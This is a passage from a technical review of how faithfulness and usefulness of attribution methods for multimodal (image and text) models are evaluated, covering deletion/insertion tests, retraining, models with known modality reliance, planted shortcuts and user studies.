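| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without calibration | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Calibration improved insertion by 0.008 and deletion by 0.013, while including indirect paths improved them by 0.140 and 0.086. Even without calibration, VTRACE did better than the best earlier methods, which averaged about 0.573 for insertion and 0.222 for deletion over the six benchmarks. The full method's averages in the main results, 0.614 and 0.182, differ slightly from the first row here, so the ablation probably used a different sample. That difference is half as large as the insertion gain from calibration.

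A separate analysis gave the image 0.7% of the credit for the answer when it counted only direct connections. The image's share rose to 1.6% with indirect paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. Most of the apparent difference in scale between images and text may have been credit that earlier methods left with the reasoning instead of tracing back to the image.

These tests depend only on the order of the tokens, so the small gain doesn't prove that calibration is unimportant. Calibration may change a modality's share a lot while changing the order only a little. Yuan and colleagues also report a score for how closely the sizes of the attributions match the changes in likelihood. VTRACE did well on it, but the ablation doesn't include that score.

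The comparison with earlier methods also gives VTRACE an advantage. Its calibration uses the likelihood of the response with inputs removed, which is close to what the tests measure. Any of the other methods could use the same three extra runs to rescale its image scores. Yuan and colleagues improved IFR by adding indirect paths, but they don't report results for IFR with calibration.

Matching the totals also doesn't make every patch comparable with every word. If the image's 60% share is spread over 176 patches and the text's 40% over 20 words, the average patch gets 0.34% and the average word 2%. The highest-ranked features can still be mostly words, and whether that ranking is right depends on how well the method divides credit within each modality.

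### A separate threshold for each modality

Someone checking an answer about a long report wants to know which paragraphs and pictures support it, and doesn't need each data type's share. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) describes a method for this that avoids putting the scores on one scale. It uses a small set of attention heads that respond to relevant evidence. An image's score is the average attention to its patches, and a passage's score is the average attention to its tokens. Because these are averages rather than sums, an image doesn't score higher just for having more patches.

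The method rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1, then applies one threshold to images and another to text. If the thresholds were 0.3 for images and 0.6 for text, for example, it would cite an image that scored 0.4 but not a passage that scored 0.5. The thresholds are those that gave the highest F1 score on 90 questions with labelled evidence. If no score passes its threshold, the method cites whichever image or passage scored highest.

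On 608 other questions, it did better than asking the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to name its sources. F1 rose from 0.485 to 0.596 when the evidence was text, from 0.617 to 0.776 when it was an image, and from 0.493 to 0.582 when it was both. It was also about seven times as fast. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't measure how much the separate thresholds contributed. All the questions came from the same 20 documents, and the thresholds may work less well on others.

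VTRACE needs extra runs of the model but no labels. *MULTATTNATTRIB* needs labels that mark the passage or picture from which another model wrote the question and answer. Its thresholds are therefore tuned to find evidence that supports an answer, which may not be what the model relied on. If a model answers from memory, a correct citation is still useful to the reader, but it doesn't explain the model's behavior. The method also can't measure what share of an answer depended on a picture, such as 70%.

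### What to report with a modality share

A reader can interpret a modality share only if the paper also gives:

- the output and its unit, with its value for the full input and for the replacements alone
- what replaced each modality
- the number and size of the pieces in each modality
- the rule for adding up their scores, with signed totals as well as absolute ones
- whether the share is an average over patients or comes from averaged scores
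- how much the share changes with new random masks and with at least one other piece size

With two or three modalities, researchers can also report Shapley values for whole modalities, which take only four or eight model runs per patient. These values still depend on the replacements and the output scale, but not on how finely the image is divided. In the example with the repeated opacity, the image would get 50%. If hiding one patch at a time had given 0%, researchers could then tell that the image matters and that its patches contain the same information.

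## Testing whether an explanation is right

When one method gives an image 0% of the credit for a prediction and another gives it 50%, there is no known correct answer to check them against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a trained model may rely on shortcuts very different from human intuition, so people's idea of the right explanation can't be the reference.

Researchers test explanations indirectly. Kibria and colleagues found that researchers apply these tests inconsistently to multimodal models, with little thought for how people take in different types of data. Most of the tests try to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on.

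### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests remove features in order from the highest score to the lowest, and insertion tests restore them in the same order. Researchers average the model's output over all the steps. A good explanation gives a low average for deletion and a high one for insertion.

In the pneumonia example, "cough" has a Shapley value of 3, the lung patch has 2, and the shoulder patch and "afebrile" have −0.5 each. The table compares that ranking with one that puts the lung patch first:

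| Features removed | Log-odds, "cough" first | Log-odds, lung patch first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first ranking correctly scores better on the test. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing such averages with those from a random order and from a search for the best order. Here a random order averages 1.83 and no order does better than 0.6.

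When pixels are masked in a real image, the model's output can also fall because the masked image is unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking random pixels made the output fall quite fast at first, even compared with masking the pixels that explanations had ranked highest. A fast fall is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, unless the output falls much more slowly when pixels are masked in random order.

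### Using the same replacement twice

The result also depends on what replaces the removed features. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared six explanation methods on 100 photographs, using 40 versions of the test with different replacements, region sizes and classifiers. The methods ranked in 17 different orders when the most important features were removed first, and in 23 when the least important were removed first. Removing the least important first passes through the same inputs as an insertion test, in reverse order. In one deletion test, integrated gradients beat two other well-known methods when pieces of random training images filled the gaps, but came last of the three when a diffusion model filled them.

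A researcher could therefore make a favoured method score best by choosing the right version of the test. This is easiest when the method itself works by hiding features, because the test can replace them with the same values. For example, a method that blackens patches of a chest X-ray gives a low score to the dark area around a collapsed lung, since black hardly changes it. A deletion test that also uses black will confirm the low score for the same reason, even if the model relies on that area.

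Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage by computing Shapley values with four replacements and testing each set with all four. Across two versions of the score, the matching replacement came first in six of the eight comparisons and a very close second in the other two. In one test, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching replacement and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. The best method of another kind scored 0.35, so Shapley values came out ahead even with the worst mismatch.

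The study also proposes a more stable score, which amounts to the insertion average minus the deletion average. A random order of features scores zero on average, whatever replaces the removed features. Using this score cut the number of different rankings across the 40 versions of the test to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. But all 40 versions used only photographs, so the study doesn't show whether the score is as stable when a test removes both image patches and words.

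### Why a joint ranking needs a joint test

Many papers run the deletion test on the image and the text separately, which can't show whether a method ranks patches correctly against words. Suppose a method multiplies every image score in the pneumonia example by 10. The order within each modality stays the same, so the results of both separate tests don't change. But the lung patch now outranks "cough", and the joint deletion average worsens from 0.6 to 0.8.

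The same thing happened when Yuan and colleagues removed VTRACE's calibration step, which rescales image scores relative to text scores. The image-only results stayed at 0.631 for insertion and 0.327 for deletion, while both joint results got slightly worse. The choice of test can also change which method scores better. On the MMStar benchmark, AttnLRP scored 0.563 on insertion and FlashTrace 0.555 when the test ranked only patches. When patches and words shared one ranking, FlashTrace led by 0.554 to 0.529. The two methods also switched places on deletion.

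A joint test replaces patches and words in different ways, which can bias its scores. If padding a word disrupts the model more than blurring a patch does, regardless of content, a method that ranks words first will score well. Repeating the test with other pairs of replacements would show how much the scores depend on the choice of replacements.

### Retraining on degraded inputs

Retraining a model on damaged inputs ensures that they resemble its training data. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, researchers replace the highest-scoring features in both the training and test data, then train a new model. If those features carried the information needed for the prediction, the new model should predict poorly.

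Wang and colleagues used ROAR+, a variant of ROAR, to test M2IB, their method for explaining CLIP. They replaced the highest-ranked quarter of pixels with an average colour or the highest-ranked half of words with padding, fine-tuned CLIP on the altered data, and tested it on intact data. The score is the percentage by which this model's loss exceeds that of a model fine-tuned on intact data.

Wang and colleagues also ran tests without retraining, and for text describing X-rays the two kinds of test ranked the methods differently. The test without retraining kept only the more important half of the words and counted how often the match with the image improved. RISE, a method that scores words by hiding random sets of them, did best with 57.2%, against 35.5% for M2IB. After retraining, M2IB did best with 16.3%, while RISE came fourth of six with 12.1%. RISE's advantage without retraining is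 consistent with the test favouring methods that also hide words. Wang and colleagues add that these methods do well on short texts because they can try every combination of words.

Retraining has its own drawback because it tests a new model. If another modality contains the same information, the new model can use that instead. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. For example, a grey patch in the outline of an enlarged heart still shows that the heart is enlarged. Rong, Leemann and colleagues describe this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and fill each gap from the neighbouring pixels to make its outline harder to see.

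### Models with known reliance

Deletion tests and retraining use only the ranking of features by importance, so they can't check a claim such as "the image contributed 70%". To check that, researchers need a model whose reliance on each data type they know in advance.

Hasić and colleagues, who developed CMA, built two such classifiers. Each input is an image of a coloured handwritten digit paired with a short text record containing a number chosen independently. One classifier has to name the digit in the image, and the other has to name the number in the text. They were right 95.4% and 100% of the time, which is possible only if each uses the correct modality. The table shows how often each method gave the correct modality the larger share, on 100 inputs per classifier, and how large the image's average share was:

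| Method | Correct, image classifier | Correct, text classifier | Image share, image classifier | Image share, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 63.1% | 51.6% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 55.9% | 30.7% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% | 51.7% | 26.5% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 91.2% | 2.0% |
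| CMA | 100% | 100% | 87.7% | 4.8% |

Input-times-gradient and KernelSHAP favoured the image on average whichever modality the classifier used, and MM-SHAP favoured the text. Each of these methods would look excellent if tested only on a classifier that used the modality it favours.

All three did respond to the model, since their image shares were higher for the image classifier, but the response was too small. If each share combines a signal that changes with the model and a fixed background, the signal is the difference between the last two columns. It makes up about 10% of MM-SHAP's total, 12% of KernelSHAP's and 7% of input-times-gradient's, compared with 89% of InterSHAP's.

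The background probably comes from small errors in the scores, which can't cancel when a method adds up absolute values. The modality with more pieces, or with the more disruptive replacement, then gets a larger total. For input-times-gradient, the scale of the input values also matters. MM-SHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values but are biased in opposite directions, so the Shapley formula can't be the cause.

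InterSHAP and CMA replace a whole modality at once, so they have no small scores to add up. This also makes the test easy for them, because replacing all the text should change almost nothing if a classifier ignores it. A perfect result is therefore a minimum requirement. It doesn't show that a method would correctly measure a 70:30 split, and the comparison included no model with such a known split. For interactions, InterSHAP's XOR tests are better evidence.

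SHAPE, which uses accuracy instead of the output for each case, correctly attributed 91.6% to the text for the text classifier. But for the image classifier, it attributed only 10.0% to the image, with 2.2% to the text and 87.8% to their interaction. The image classifier probably stopped working when its text was blank, even though it didn't need any information from the text. It makes its prediction from the vector of the last token in the input, and a blank text may disrupt that vector. The classifier would then be accurate only when both inputs are present, which SHAPE counts as interaction.

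The comparison has other limits. The data were synthetic, both classifiers used the same underlying model (Gemma-3-4B), and CMA's developers ran all the competing methods. EAGLE and MultiViz were designed to find and display evidence, so the developers had to add up each method's scores to get a share for each modality. Other settings might have improved some of the results. But the failures of MM-SHAP, KernelSHAP and input-times-gradient are large enough that anyone who reports a share from these methods should first try them on a model whose reliance on each modality is known.

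### Planted shortcuts

If a method's background were the same for every input, it would cancel out in comparisons between two cases from the same model. Hasić and colleagues ran a second test that depends on such comparisons. They trained classifiers on data with planted shortcuts and checked whether predictions based on a shortcut stood out.

In the digit data, a 3 × 3 pixel mark in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line in the text indicated the class in another 2%. In a set of 2,182 chest X-rays with reports, a hospital tag on the image indicated "abnormal" in 6%. The researchers tested only cases in which the classifier had followed one of these shortcuts against the other evidence. They compared each prediction's image, text and interaction scores with those of a reference group, and measured how unusual the prediction was by its distance from its 25th nearest neighbour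 in that group.

The table shows how well this measure separated shortcut cases from normal ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing). It also shows how well each method located the image shortcuts, as the area where the explanation and the shortcut overlap divided by the total area they cover:

| Method | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Location, digits | Location, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
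| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | None | None |
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

MM-SHAP did worse than guessing, so its background evidently doesn't cancel out. InterSHAP detected shortcuts as well as CMA did, but it can't locate them because it scores only whole modalities. CMA is particularly well suited to small, removable marks such as the corner mark and the hospital tag, because it searches for a small edit that changes the prediction, and removing the mark is such an edit. A shortcut such as the overall brightness of images from one scanner has no specific location.

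The detection results come from small groups, each with at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-rays. When the researchers flagged cases at a threshold of 10%, CMA caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But with only ten normal X-rays, there could be no false alarms even if the actual rate were as high as about one in four.

The method also works only for rare shortcuts. The reference groups contained 200 digit inputs or 100 X-rays, with four examples of each shortcut. A prediction based on the hospital tag was therefore far from its 25th nearest neighbour. If 30 of the 100 reference X-rays had carried the tag and the classifier had followed it each time, the same prediction would have had enough close neighbours to look normal. A shortcut can also look normal if it is in the modality the model usually relies on. The X-ray classifier normally relied on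 the report, with an average text share of 71.7%, so reliance on an image tag stood out, but reliance on a misleading phrase in the report might not have.

This is a serious weakness, because a common shortcut affects more patients than a rare one. A reference group that experts have checked for shortcuts would help, but only with shortcuts they know to look for. Reviewers could also inspect CMA's edits for a random sample of ordinary predictions. If removing the same hospital tag repeatedly changed the prediction, they would find the shortcut even though no single case looked unusual.

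### An early test on brain scans

Jin, Li and Hamarneh ran an earlier test at both levels in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*. They applied 16 heatmap methods to networks that grade brain tumours from four types of MRI scan, treating each type as a modality. Their score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), checks whether a heatmap highlights the right place in the right scan:

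MSFI = Σ φₘ × (share of heatmap m inside the marked region) / Σ φₘ

Here φₘ is the importance of scan type m. If only one type matters, MSFI is the fraction of that scan's heatmap inside the tumour.

Jin and colleagues generated artificial scans in which the tumour's shape indicated its grade, so they knew what a correct explanation should highlight. The shape was always correct in the scan type T1C and correct 70% of the time in FLAIR. When the two conflicted, the trained network's prediction matched the shape in T1C in 99% of cases, so a faithful heatmap should highlight the tumour in T1C. The best of the 16 methods, guided backpropagation, scored 0.49, and 14 scored 0.23 or less. The scores may be low partly because Jin and colleagues first smoothed every heatmap, which spreads some of it outside the tumour. On real scans, most of the methods did better at the simpler task of ranking the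 four scan types.

There is reason to doubt even guided backpropagation, the method that performed best. Wang and colleagues describe a check that replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers. This erases what the model learned, so the explanation should change, but heatmaps from guided backpropagation hardly do. The method may have won because it highlights edges and the two tumour grades differed in outline. A method can therefore do well on a test with a known answer even if it would highlight the same place in any model.

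These networks and heatmap methods are now mostly of historical interest, but the lesson about testing both levels still applies, because a method can rank the modalities correctly and still highlight the wrong features within them.

### Agreement with experts

Many medical studies instead test whether an explanation matches what a doctor would look at. This is often called plausibility, and it differs from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation shows what the model used. If a model relies on a hospital tag in an image, a radiologist would rate a faithful heatmap poorly because it highlights the tag, but would give a good rating to one that highlights the lungs, even though it hides the model's reliance on the tag.

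Six neurosurgeons rated heatmaps for Jin and colleagues. One gave a heatmap 75 out of 100 because it showed the tumour well in FLAIR but should have prioritised T1C. If the network relied on FLAIR, however, the heatmap deserved full marks for faithfulness. The neurosurgeons also agreed little with each other, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Methods that agree about equally well with experts can differ a lot on other tests. Wang and colleagues compared image explanations with boxes that experts drew on chest X-rays. The overlap was 22.6% for M2IB, 21.7% for Chefer and colleagues' method and 21.6% for a simple gradient map. In the retraining test on the same X-rays, M2IB scored 38.7% and the other two about 25%. Expert markings also tend to cover only the image, as in Qin and colleagues' chest X-ray study.

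Experts can still reveal that something is wrong. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They called the highlighted areas "very broad and generic", and the measured overlap was low. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. If the heatmaps are faithful, this distrust is justified because the model relies on the wrong areas. If they are not, the radiologists may be rejecting a good model because of a bad explanation.

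Jin and colleagues observed that the neurosurgeons in their study tended to assume a heatmap was faithful to the model, and to accept or reject the model's suggestion according to how sensible the heatmap looked. This was a poor guide in their data, because the plausibility scores for correct and incorrect predictions largely overlapped. A hospital should therefore test faithfulness before asking doctors for their opinion.

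### Do these explanations help people?

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone make a better decision. Few studies have tested whether explanations of fused models improve decisions. Rüffer, Mateja and Heinzl (2026) reviewed the field in *Explaining Multimodal AI Predictions* and found no framework for how the content of a multimodal explanation affects people's reasoning. They sorted existing methods into four groups by what the methods convey about the modalities, and used cognitive psychology to form hypotheses, for future experiments to test, about how each group might affect users.

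One way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict what a model will do. In *MultiViz*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed people explanations of three models and asked them to guess the outputs. People who saw only the importance of features within each modality were right 55.0%, 50.0% and 71.7% of the time for the three models. Adding interactions between modalities raised this to 65.0%, 53.7% and 76.7%. The improvement is encouraging, but each version of the explanation had only three users, so differences between the users could account for it.

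Other studies measure which explanations people prefer. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants preferred a box around the finding combined with a written report, which they rated 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. But "multimodal" there describes the format of the explanation rather than the model, and a preference doesn't show that diagnoses improved.

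*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on decisions. In a preregistered experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate predictions from the photographs and from the specifications. The combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether the two predictions agreed or conflicted.

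Seeing the separate conclusions made people follow the advice more often when the conclusions agreed, whether or not the advice was right, and made no difference when they conflicted. People therefore got no better at spotting errors. Written explanations improved accuracy, but also by making people follow the advice more often. This helps on average if the advice is usually right, but does harm whenever it is wrong.

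The experiment tested separate conclusions rather than attribution scores, and used cars rather than patients. It was also designed so that agreement was uninformative, whereas in practice agreement may be a good sign. Still, the result supports Agarwal's worry that a clinician who sees two matching explanations side by side will take one as confirmation of the other. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice. Another experiment would be needed to test whether either change helps people catch more errors.
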